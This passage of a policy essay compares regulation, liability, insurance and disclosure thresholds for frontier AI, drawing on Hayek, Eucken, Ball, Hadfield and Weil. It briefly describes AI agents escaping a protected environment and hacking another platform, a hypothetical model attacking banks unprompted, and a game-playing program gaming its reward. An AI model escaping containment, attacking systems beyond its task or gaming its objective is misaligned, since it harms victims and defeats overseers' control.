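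Hayek's 1945 essay gives this reading some support. He describes monopoly as the delegation of planning to organised industries, and calls it a "halfway house" between central planning and competition. But the market has changed since Acemoglu wrote. It now has at least five large developers, and open models trail the best by months, so a fear of two companies looks too narrow, although the general worry about concentration still applies.

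Acemoglu's conclusion also leaves open what kind of regulation to adopt. Rules that help new companies enter the market would disperse knowledge and decisions. A single licensing authority would add another centre of decision-making and might shield the leading companies from newcomers. His argument therefore supports competition policy more clearly than case-by-case control of models.

### Freedom under general rules

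Hayek's other argument would hold even if officials were well informed. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he describes the rule of law as government "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand". People can then foresee how the authorities will use force, and can plan their lives accordingly.

*The Constitution of Liberty* explains why people governed by general rules are free. Hayek thinks it is useful to know that setting fire to a neighbour's house leads to prison, in the same way that it is useful to know that a bonfire on the living-room floor will burn down one's own house. Both facts rule out some choices and leave a person to decide among the rest, whereas a command makes that person carry out someone else's purpose. A general rule avoids this because the lawmaker does not know whom it will affect, and the judge has no choice about the result.

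Hayek held that true laws are general, applying to future cases and naming nobody. They are also known and certain, so that people can predict what courts will do, and they apply equally to everyone, including the government that makes them. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, whose first volume appeared in 1973, he drafted a model constitution to protect such laws. One assembly would make general rules and another would direct the government's own work, so that politicians could not pass off orders as laws.

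Hayek's arguments still allow safety regulation. He accepts that a state may ban phosphorus matches or night work for everyone, although he suspects that lawmakers usually underestimate the drawbacks, especially the inventions that such rules prevent. He also accepts some licences, for example to sell poisons or firearms, provided that anyone who meets the published requirements has a right to the licence and can enforce that right in court. He rejects licences that depend on an official's view of something like "local need", along with official decisions about who may supply a product, at what price and in what quantity.

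Hayek even accepts some action against particular people's property. Officials may close an infected well, kill a farmer's cattle to stop a disease, or pull down houses to stop a fire. They need some discretion, but an independent court must be able to decide whether their measures were necessary for the purpose of the law. Where the state has to override private rights in the public interest, Hayek wants it to pay full compensation, partly to make officials hesitate.

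These conditions allow more control of AI than many of Hayek's admirers would like. A statute could set a fixed limit on hacking ability and give every developer whose model stays below it a right to release that model. Calder would then need permission to release Heron, but the permission would not depend on anyone's preferences. The conditions would also allow a power to withdraw Heron after an attack, just as they allow a power to close an infected well. A statute that forbade models posing "unacceptable risk in the opinion of the regulator" would fail the conditions, because a court could not say what the law required of Calder.

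Hayek's objection is to decisions that no court can check against a rule, so it does not cover all outcome-steering. Effective court review would still be hard to provide, because judges would have to understand the tests, and a court that took a year to review an order would give little protection to a company whose model is obsolete in six months.

### Where Hayek parts from Eucken

Eucken thought a society should choose its economic constitution deliberately, while Hayek put more trust in rules that nobody designed. Hayek held that most useful rules grew through trial and error over generations and so reflect experience that no living person could fully explain. In his view, legislators may improve a rule, but they should first try to find out what it does.

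On this view, courts should extend the existing law of negligence, property and contract to AI as disputes arise. Ball acknowledges that judges can adapt the law to harms that have occurred, while legislators have to guess. But rules evolve only if there are plenty of cases to learn from, and Ball notes that most lawsuits are settled or dismissed, so few produce a precedent. Frontier AI also has few developers, and its models change within months. Hayek's preference for letting rules evolve suits ordinary harms, such as bad advice from a chatbot, which will produce many moderate-sized disputes. For harms that a society can bear at most once, Eucken's willingness to design rules in advance seems the better guide.

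Hayek also worried less about private monopoly. In *The Road to Serfdom*, he claimed that technological change does not make competition impossible, and he suspected that governments were often responsible for monopolies. He was wary of giving officials the discretion that Eucken's monopoly office would have had to act against particular monopolists. This caution fits his view of the rule of law, but it leaves him with less to offer if the cost of computing power limits frontier AI to a few companies without state help.

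### Can a rule for five companies be general?

A frontier AI law might bind only five companies, and everyone voting on it would know which ones even if the text didn't name them. Hayek admitted that a legislature can define a class in abstract terms that fit only known persons, or even one person, and that nobody had found a fully satisfactory way to tell a fair classification from an unfair one.

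Hayek did suggest a test, under which a distinction is acceptable if people inside and outside the class both recognise it as justified. They need not be unanimous, but their views should not depend on whether they belong to the class. A distinction that only the insiders favour is a privilege, and one that only the outsiders favour is discrimination.

The test gives odd results when the class has only five members. Suppose all five developers support a costly reporting duty because they can afford it and smaller rivals cannot, and the public supports it because it sounds safe. The duty passes, although it works partly as a privilege for the five. Suppose instead that all five oppose a duty to pay for the damage their models cause. The test makes this duty look like discrimination, even though companies that harm strangers usually oppose paying for the harm. The insiders' agreement means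 more when the class is large and varied, like people above a certain age, than when its members share one commercial interest.

The test works better as a question about reasons. Would Calder's managers accept the duty if they ran a hospital that Heron might attack? Would the hospital's managers still want it if they ran Calder? A duty to test for dangerous hacking ability would probably pass both questions, but a threshold that a legislator set just above a local company's largest model would not.

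Hayek also suggests asking whether lawmakers can foresee how a law will affect particular people. He writes that equality before the law is incompatible with predictably benefiting or harming known persons. Almost any frontier AI law fails this test when it is enacted. A fixed compute threshold may become more general over time, because more companies cross it as computing gets cheaper. But it also becomes less well targeted, because, as Ball points out, it then covers smaller companies whose models are no longer at the frontier.

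Ball would rather regulate the leading companies than individual models, since a company lasts longer than any version of its software. This is sensible as engineering, but it makes the class of regulated parties narrower and more permanent. Ball accepts that it also raises the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the companies it is meant to restrain.

Generality therefore cannot protect five companies as well as it protects five million people. Hayek's other safeguards do not depend on how many parties a rule covers, so developers can still insist that their duties be certain, that nobody be able to grant exemptions, that an independent court be able to review decisions, and that the government's own models obey the same rules.

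### Private regulators under public supervision

Ball and Hadfield both propose addressing the knowledge problem through competition among government-supervised private regulators, which would work out how to make AI safe. The idea comes largely from earlier work by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. Ball connects it with Hayek's distinction between an order based on process and one based on a particular goal.

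In Ball's version, a legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside appointees. The commission licenses private bodies that have technical and legal competence and are independent of the industry. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards. Developers can join any of these bodies or none. A developer that joins undergoes a yearly audit, and in return people cannot sue it in tort, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, when a customer misuses its model. The protection lapses if the developer behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body can withdraw it from a developer that breaks the standards.

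If a criminal used Heron to rob a bank, the bank could not normally sue a certified Calder. It could sue if Heron escaped while Calder was using it internally. An attack that Heron carried out while working unattended for a customer who had not asked for the attack would be harder to classify. Ball defends the protection by comparing AI with electricity and telephones, whose suppliers do not pay for their customers' crimes. He would also consider a weaker version that excludes very large losses, such as those above $500 million. That version seems better, since the largest losses are the main reason to regulate frontier models.

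Hadfield would make participation compulsory. The government sets required outcomes, for example that a model must not help a terrorist build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. It then licenses private regulators, which turn each outcome into technical requirements and check that developers meet them. Every developer covered by the law has to hire one, and good standing with its regulator counts as good standing with the government. Officials would need to know whether the private regulators' methods achieve the required result, but not how to make Heron safe.

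American finance already has something similar. A private body called FINRA writes and enforces rules for securities dealers, and a federal agency has to approve those rules. But FINRA has no competitors, and some scholars think it has come to behave like a government department. Hadfield wants several regulators so that they invest in better tests and the government can close a bad one without leaving the industry unsupervised.

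SB 813, a 2025 California bill, proposed a version of this idea. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in court. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year.

Developers may shop for the most lenient regulator. Under Ball's remedy, if a regulator overlooks serious failings and one of its clients causes a disaster, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and all its other clients lose their protection from lawsuits too. Calder would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known for going easy on its rivals. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and the commission may be unwilling to use it. If one regulator certified three of the five largest developers, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission would face great pressure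 to find another solution. The threat is more credible if there are many regulators of similar size, but 5 to 15 developers may not provide enough business to support many.

The small number of clients also makes capture more likely. Hadfield argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones and may be harder, because they lose their whole business if they fail and their budgets do not depend on politicians. Ball adds that a single public regulator would attract lobbying from teachers, doctors, lawyers and others whose work AI threatens. These are fair points about public agencies, but a private regulator with four clients could lose a quarter of its income by being strict with one of them, while a disaster that would make it lose its licence may never happen. Ball suggests limits on staff from the industry and a duty to sell shares in AI developers. Neither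 measure changes who pays the fees. Assigning developers to regulators at random would, but it would also give up much of the competition that Hadfield and Ball want.

The most serious problem is how to measure success. For self-driving cars, the government can compare accident rates with those of human drivers and identify a poor regulator within months. Frontier AI laws mainly address events that may not happen for years, if at all. A decade without a biological attack would not show that a regulator's tests were good. The government would have to judge the tests directly, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Hadfield recognises that a science of AI evaluation has still to be built, and hopes that competing regulators will build it. Ball would start without numerical targets and let lawmakers add them as data on incidents accumulates. Private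 regulators could therefore prove themselves first on frequent harms such as fraud, where the government would soon notice a bad one. For the rarest and largest harms, public officials would still need enough expertise of their own to tell a good test from a lenient one.

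## Liability for harm

Under a liability rule, no regulator, public or private, has to decide how developers should make a model safe. If Calder expects to pay for the damage Heron does, it has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the damage it prevents, including precautions no official has thought of. Eucken made liability one of his principles. It also fits Hayek's argument about knowledge, because the company that knows most about the model chooses the safeguards. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*.

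### Negligence, strict liability and product liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this test, a company is negligent if it left out a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The law treats such activities as abnormally dangerous, meaning they are uncommon and can do great harm even when done carefully. Weil thinks the law should treat frontier AI development the same way.

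Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. The defect may be a flawed design, a mistake in making a single item, or a missing warning. Victims don't have to prove carelessness, but in design cases courts often ask whether a safer design was reasonably available, which is close to asking whether the manufacturer was careless. It has been unclear whether an AI model counts as a product. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide. The court accepted that a chatbot app could be a product and let the claim proceed, because it concerned the app's design and not the ideas the app expressed.

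Suppose Heron breaks into a bank while working unattended for a customer. In a negligence case, the bank has to prove that Calder left out a reasonable safeguard. In a product case, it has to prove that Heron was defective. Under strict liability, it has to prove only that Heron did the damage. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when a few laboratories hold the evidence about training and testing. The institute has drafted a strict liability bill for American states to adopt, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (Tsalidis, 2026), and a separate *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026).

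Strict liability is also the purest form of framework-setting of the three, because no regulator or court judges Calder's precautions. In a negligence case, a court judges them after the event and has wide discretion over what counts as "reasonable". Strict liability also makes a careful developer pay for the risk that remains, so it affects whether Calder builds Heron at all. Hospitals and banks may gain far more from Heron than they pay for it. If Calder pays for all the harm Heron does but collects only part of the benefit, it may shelve a model that would have done more good than harm.

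### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, gives the standard account of when a government should rely on liability and when on safety regulation. Shavell argues that the choice depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether it will face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

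Who knows more about the risks is mostly a reason to favour liability for frontier AI, because Calder has Heron, its training records and the staff who built it. But officials may know more than Calder about some of the dangers, such as how hard it is to make a particular biological weapon, and much of that information is secret. Where neither side knows what a model will do, comparing their knowledge gives little help.

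Whether a developer can pay damages depends on the size of the harm. Any large developer can compensate a company that loses a few million dollars to a faulty program, but the catastrophes that frontier AI laws address could cost more than a developer owns.

The chance of a lawsuit is hard to estimate. A criminal who uses Heron may leave no trace of which model was used. Even when the model is known, Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility may be divided among the model's maker, a cloud provider, the business that customised it and the user who gave it a task. Developers can also use contracts to shift responsibility to their customers. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would have barred enforcement of contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section* summary. Weil is more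 hopeful, arguing in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that harms from AI will often be concentrated and traceable to particular systems. This seems plausible for an agent that leaves logs on its developer's servers, but much less so for an open-weight model that someone runs at home.

Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only when somebody sues, while a regulator has to supervise every company, including the careful ones. With only 5 to 15 frontier developers, this saving is small. A competent agency would cost very little compared with a $100 billion accident, and a single trial about the inner workings of a model could be expensive.

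The four conditions therefore favor liability for ordinary harms and some regulation for catastrophic ones. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. This counts against Ball's proposal to shield certified developers from some lawsuits, since a developer that meets the regulator's minimum may still know of a cheap precaution that the regulator has missed.

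### When a company cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if its assets are smaller than the damages it could owe. Even a very rich company can be judgment-proof if the harm it could cause is large enough.

Suppose a precaution would cost Calder $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance that Heron causes $100 billion of harm from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would prevent $100 million of expected harm a year (0.1% of $100 billion), which is twice its cost, so Calder should take it.

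But suppose Calder has only $20 billion of assets. It loses the same $20 billion whether the harm is $20 billion or $100 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 0.1% of $20 billion, or $20 million a year. The precaution costs $50 million a year, so a company that considers only its own money would take it only if it had at least $50 billion at stake.

This assumes that victims always sue and win. If they might not, Calder's expected saving shrinks in proportion:

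| What Calder has at stake | Yearly saving if victims always sue and win | If the chance is 50% | If the chance is 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| $100 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

At a 50% chance, the precaution is worth its cost to Calder only if Calder has at least $100 billion to lose. Below 50%, it isn't worth the cost however wealthy Calder is, because Calder never owes more than the harm it caused.

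Negligence does somewhat better in this example, provided a court would recognise that leaving out the precaution was negligent. By taking the precaution, Calder would then escape liability entirely and avoid a 0.2% chance of losing $20 billion, which is worth $40 million a year. That is still less than the precaution's $50 million cost, but a company with $25 billion at stake would now comply. Strict liability, however, is easier for victims to use.

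The threat of damages deters a company only up to the amount its owners could lose, including the value of its future business. Alphabet, Google's parent, is worth trillions of dollars and could pay for a $100 billion accident. A younger developer might be bankrupted by one, and a rich group could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary with few assets. Managers also care about their reputations and about avoiding prison, which this calculation leaves out. Even so, liability gives the weakest incentive to be careful to the developers with the least to lose, some of whom will be trying hardest to catch up.

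### What insolvency does to claimants

Liability affects companies' incentives, but victims also need the money. If the company that harmed them goes bankrupt, they may recover only part of what it owes them, or nothing. Under American law, a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Lenders with security over its assets are normally paid first, and the costs of the bankruptcy are also paid before ordinary claims. People with injury claims usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. A buyer can often take the business free of old claims, so the product may stay on the market while the people it harmed can claim only against the money from the sale.

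If, hypothetically, $16 million remained to pay claims worth $160 million, each claimant would receive ten cents on the dollar, even after proving their whole claim. Insurance or other defendants may add to that. In the suits over Character.AI's chatbots that the Tech Justice Law Project lists, families sued Google and Character.AI's two founders as well as the company. But someone harmed by a small developer without a rich partner would have nobody else to sue.

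### Compulsory insurance

The simplest remedy is to make Calder buy insurance. If it had to insure the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $200 million a year without the precaution and $100 million with it, so Calder would save $100 million by spending $50 million. Insurance of $30 billion on top of its own $20 billion would be just enough to make the precaution worthwhile. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's package of proposals, which includes raising the required cover as a model's dangerous capabilities increase.

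The scheme works only if the insurer can tell whether Calder has taken the precaution and estimate how much it reduces the risk. If the premium is the same either way, insurance removes both Calder's financial risk and its reason to be careful. Insurers usually set prices from records of past claims, but no such records exist for AI catastrophes. Douglas, in *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, adds that insurers struggle to judge which failures a developer could have foreseen and what caused them.

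Supporters can reply that insurers would have a strong reason to learn. They could inspect laboratories, pay for better tests and refuse to cover a model they did not understand. Competing insurers would then do much of what Ball and Hadfield assign to private regulators but, unlike those regulators, would lose their own money if they were too lenient. This is attractive, but an insurer may be content to collect premiums for years on a risk that would bankrupt it.

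Insurers may also refuse to sell enough cover. Governments faced this problem with nuclear power. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 led to a system in which reactor operators buy private insurance and share the cost of a large accident among themselves. But the law caps their total payment, so they do not bear the cost of damage above the cap.

### Punitive damages for near misses

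Weil's more original proposal deals with uninsurable risks, meaning harms so large that no court could collect the compensation. If Heron might cause a disaster that bankrupts Calder, the threat of a lawsuit afterwards does little to deter Calder. Weil would therefore make Calder pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it has been running the larger risk. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* describes this as pulling the expected liability forward through punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss.

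In the example, Calder's assets cover $20 billion of a $100 billion disaster. At a yearly chance of 0.2%, the uncovered $80 billion amounts to $160 million of expected harm a year. Suppose Heron also has a 2% yearly chance of causing a near miss, perhaps an attack on one bank that does $50 million of damage before someone stops it. A court would have to add $8 billion, which Calder could pay, to the compensation for that near miss, because a 2% yearly chance of paying that sum costs Calder $160 million a year on average.

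If Calder had taken the precaution, the uncovered risk would be half as large and the award would fall to $4 billion. Calder would then save $80 million a year in expected punitive damages and $20 million in ordinary liability, which together equal the precaution's full benefit to society.

The calculation is simple here because the court knows the figures. A real court would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. Experts may differ on that probability by a factor of ten or more, so the same near miss might cost Calder $800 million or $80 billion. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks technical researchers to help with the calculation. Better evidence would narrow the range, but probably not enough for Calder to predict what it would owe, and a liability rule cannot guide Calder well without that predictability.

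Calder might also respond by preventing the near misses without making the large attack any less likely. If $10 million a year would stop Heron from ever attacking a single bank, Calder could spend it to avoid $160 million in expected damages. The public would also lose the warnings that near misses provide. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this problem and answers that the award should depend heavily on how far preventing this kind of accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. That adjustment is right in theory, but it requires the court to estimate one more quantity.

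American law is another obstacle. Courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The $8 billion award would be 160 times the compensation.

Some risks fall outside the scheme. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil concedes that punitive damages cannot help with a disaster that is unlikely to be preceded by any warning, and that courts cannot sensibly hold a company liable for prompting its rivals to move faster and take less care. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard liability as a gap-filler until governments adopt proper regulation. Weil disagrees and wants liability at the centre of AI policy, but these concessions leave many of the most dangerous risks to regulation.

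### Minimum capital

A government could instead require Calder to hold more assets, as it does with banks. In the example, raising Calder's assets from $20 billion to $50 billion would be enough. This would not require an insurer to price the risk or a court to imagine a disaster. The requirement could be a general rule that applies above a published capability threshold.

Keeping an extra $30 billion in safe assets would also be expensive. If it cost Calder even 1% a year, the bill would be $300 million, six times the cost of the precaution itself. The comparison is a little unfair because the extra capital would encourage other precautions too, but a legislature that knew about this one would do better to require it directly. Calder might prefer to count its data centres towards the total, but they could lose much of their value in the same disaster, especially if governments reacted by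 banning models like Heron.

A high capital requirement also keeps out newcomers, which conflicts with Eucken's principle of open markets. Compulsory insurance has the same effect to a lesser degree. A cheaper variant would make a parent company liable for its subsidiaries' accidents. That would stop a rich group from using a poor subsidiary to avoid paying damages, but it would do nothing about an independent developer with few assets.

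### The law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law (*Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined*). Victims do not have to prove carelessness. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. These powers partly address the problem of evidence hidden inside laboratories.

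The directive would still do little after an attack on a payment system. Only individuals can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and loss of data. A bank could not use it against Calder. Neither could a customer whose savings disappeared, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses. Calder would also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country had removed that defence. This could matter a lot for models whose capabilities are still being discovered by their makers.

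The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with some of these cases by making negligence claims under national law easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A business that Heron harms therefore has to rely on whichever member state's contract and negligence law applies.

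The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules, but that law may not cover an AI agent that acts on its own. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to prove when no human wanted the attack. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents address who pays for damage by such agents or how careful their developers have to be. A federal policy framework that The Fulcrum describes would not hold developers responsible when a third party misuses their tools. Under that framework, if a criminal directed Heron's attack, the victims could sue only the criminal.

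Congress has several proposals before it. On 7 October 2026, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care, a standard known as strict liability. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to negligence, since developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the bill covers both civil and criminal liability. A separate Senate draft includes a duty of care. None of these is law, but the Democrats won both chambers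 in November and are preparing more liability bills, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

### When a court orders a company to stop

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the defendants from developing or deploying new AI models, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, and are not seeking compensation. The *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with an incident in July, when hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's platform. It relies on a California statute against unfair business practices. The practices the nonprofits call unlawful include developing superintelligence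 and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. Damages let Calder release Heron if it is willing to pay for the consequences, while an injunction takes that decision away from the company. A judge writes the injunction for a named company after hearing the facts and has considerable discretion over its terms, and the order fixes the result. An order to stop developing new models is therefore outcome-steering by the four questions that separate the two philosophies, even though the court is applying a general law.

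If Calder failed to publish a safety framework that a statute required, an order to publish it would only enforce the rule. But the statute in the San Francisco case does not mention frontier models, so a judge who granted the freeze would have to decide which models count as new or too dangerous, and when the defendants could start again. The judge would be making a licensing authority's decisions without technical staff.

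The nonprofits still have a serious argument, which follows from the judgment-proof problem. Courts have long granted injunctions where money would be an inadequate remedy, as it plainly is if the defendant could never pay or the victims would be dead. The case for stopping an activity beforehand therefore gets stronger as the threat of damages gets weaker. But an injunction would bind only the companies in the suit. Chinese laboratories and other developers could continue, and the judge has no power to write a rule for the whole industry.

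## Disclosure duties and thresholds

Courts, insurers and customers can respond to a dangerous model only if they know about it. Disclosure duties require developers to publish or report what they know, and leave the response to others. A hospital that reads Calder's test results can choose a different model, an insurer can raise Calder's premium, and a legislature can change the law. Disclosure is framework-setting because no official has to direct Calder. It also supplies some of the evidence that victims need in a liability case.

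### Who can use the information

When a developer publishes its safety policy, outsiders can see what it has promised. An investor can compare Calder's policy with those of its rivals. A bank that sues Calder for negligence can point to any safeguard that Calder listed but did not implement, although the threat of such a lawsuit also gives Calder a reason to promise little.

A model report covers a single model. Besides the risk assessments, California's version covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, according to the think tank Brookings. Customers can use the report to choose between models, and researchers can use it to judge whether the tests support the developer's conclusions.

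Incident reports should be most useful to insurers, who lack past claims to set prices from. But developers in California file them confidentially, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* by Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The office will start publishing a report on incidents in 2027, but the news site CalMatters notes that it will be anonymised, so the public will not learn which models were involved. Legislators can still look for patterns in it. An insurer would have to demand Calder's own records as a condition of cover.

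All these documents depend on managers telling the truth. Whistleblower protection lets an employee tell officials that a published test result is false without losing their job. California's law protects employees whose work involves assessing the risk of critical safety incidents, CalMatters (2025) reported shortly before it took effect. An engineer from another team who discovers the same false result may therefore have no protection under the act.

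### Deciding who has to disclose

A threshold decides which models or companies have these duties. For a compute threshold, anyone can estimate a model's position from two numbers:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations used in training, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (words and parts of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

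Suppose Calder trains a smaller model, called Egret, with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

Egret is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations but below California's 10^26. To reach California's threshold with the same number of parameters, Calder would have to train Egret on about 42 trillion tokens.

In 2024, Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that training compute was the most suitable measure then available, because it correlates with a model's capabilities and risks. The AI developer Cohere disagreed, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) cites growing evidence that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. A law could instead use revenue, measured capability or a company's spending on AI, but each of these has its own gaps:

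| Trigger | Can Calder know in advance? | What it tends to miss | What it tends to include needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, roughly | Small models with strong abilities | Ordinary models, once computing is cheap |
| Revenue | Yes | Well-funded laboratories with nothing to sell yet | Large companies with harmless models |
| Measured capability | No | Abilities that nobody tested for | Models that score well on tests but are safe in use |
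| Company's spending on AI | Yes | Small companies that build on other developers' models | Big spenders whose models lag behind |

Of the four measures, capability is the closest to the danger itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop a capability-based definition. But if a bad test result brings new duties, developers have a reason not to run the test. The government could run the tests itself, but it would still need a cruder measure to decide which models to test. It therefore makes sense to use compute or spending to decide who must test and report, and to base heavier duties on the results.

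### When the measure stops tracking the danger

Compute and revenue are proxies, or measurable stand-ins for what a lawmaker cares about. *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, uses its title phrase for a legal rule that relies unsuccessfully on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. OpenAI, for example, once trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. The program never finished the race because it could score more by driving in circles and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

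A proxy can work well without being perfect, as a speed limit does. Trouble starts when technology changes or somebody finds a gap. The article gives several examples:

- In 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they did not break the treaty.
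- In 1992, Congress wrote detailed rules for digital tape recorders, which it expected to become common in homes. The definition left out recordings stored on computer hard drives. A court found that an early MP3 player was outside the law, which became obsolete in less than six years.
- In 2011, Nevada defined driverless cars so broadly that many new cars with automatic collision avoidance met the definition. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

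American export controls on supercomputers are the closest parallel to AI thresholds. In 1991, the controls covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times, reaching 85 billion in 2000. By then, anyone could link many uncontrolled computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The government still kept using this measure until 2006.

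Training-compute thresholds can go wrong in a similar way. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can train models above a fixed threshold, and as training methods improve, the models below it become more capable. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* concludes that any compute threshold will soon cover models that are no longer dangerous and miss some dangerous ones.

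Compute used after training causes another problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a reasoning model does better on many tasks when it has more time to think. Egret might therefore fail to break into a bank with little compute and succeed with more, although its training compute is the same. A customer might also run hundreds of copies of Egret together.

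Calder can also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. If Egret learns from Heron, it may acquire much of Heron's hacking ability for a fraction of the compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends adding the compute of such "teacher" models to the total, and warns that developers could otherwise leave large parts of their work out of the count. It also recommends counting repeated calculations and abandoned versions. These rules are sensible for Calder, which knows how it trained Heron, but they are harder to apply to an outsider who distils Heron by sending it millions of questions, because the outsider doesn't know how much compute Heron took.

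A developer could avoid a company-level threshold by dividing its research between two companies. For example, if a law applies above $1 billion of yearly research spending, a developer that spends $1.2 billion could keep each company below the limit. The law can prevent this by adding up the spending of affiliates, as California does for revenue. It is unclear how to treat two laboratories that have no common owner but share an investor and exchange results.

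### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan still prefer to aim the law at companies. In their illustrative text, a developer is covered if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The text doesn't combine related companies' spending, although the article mentions groups of closely related companies as a possible target.

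Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like banking than medicine. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve it as a product. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so regulators also supervise the bank. Similarly, a widely used AI model needs constant monitoring, and its safety depends on the systems around it.

Some dangers do not come from any single model. Calder might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its security. It might also combine a powerful agent that knows little biology with a weaker model that has dangerous biological data. A duty that covers only Heron would miss these dangers. A high spending threshold also spares start-ups.

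Critics would regulate uses instead. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that rules target use cases and impact, and an article in Tech Policy Press warns that a focus on compute could divert attention from better indicators of harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that a customer usually can't detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training. They also argue that rules on uses can be more burdensome because they apply to far more people, and cite a Texas bill that might have required a small business to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. Both replies are convincing for the gravest risks, but neither is an argument against narrow rules on particular uses, such as in medicine.

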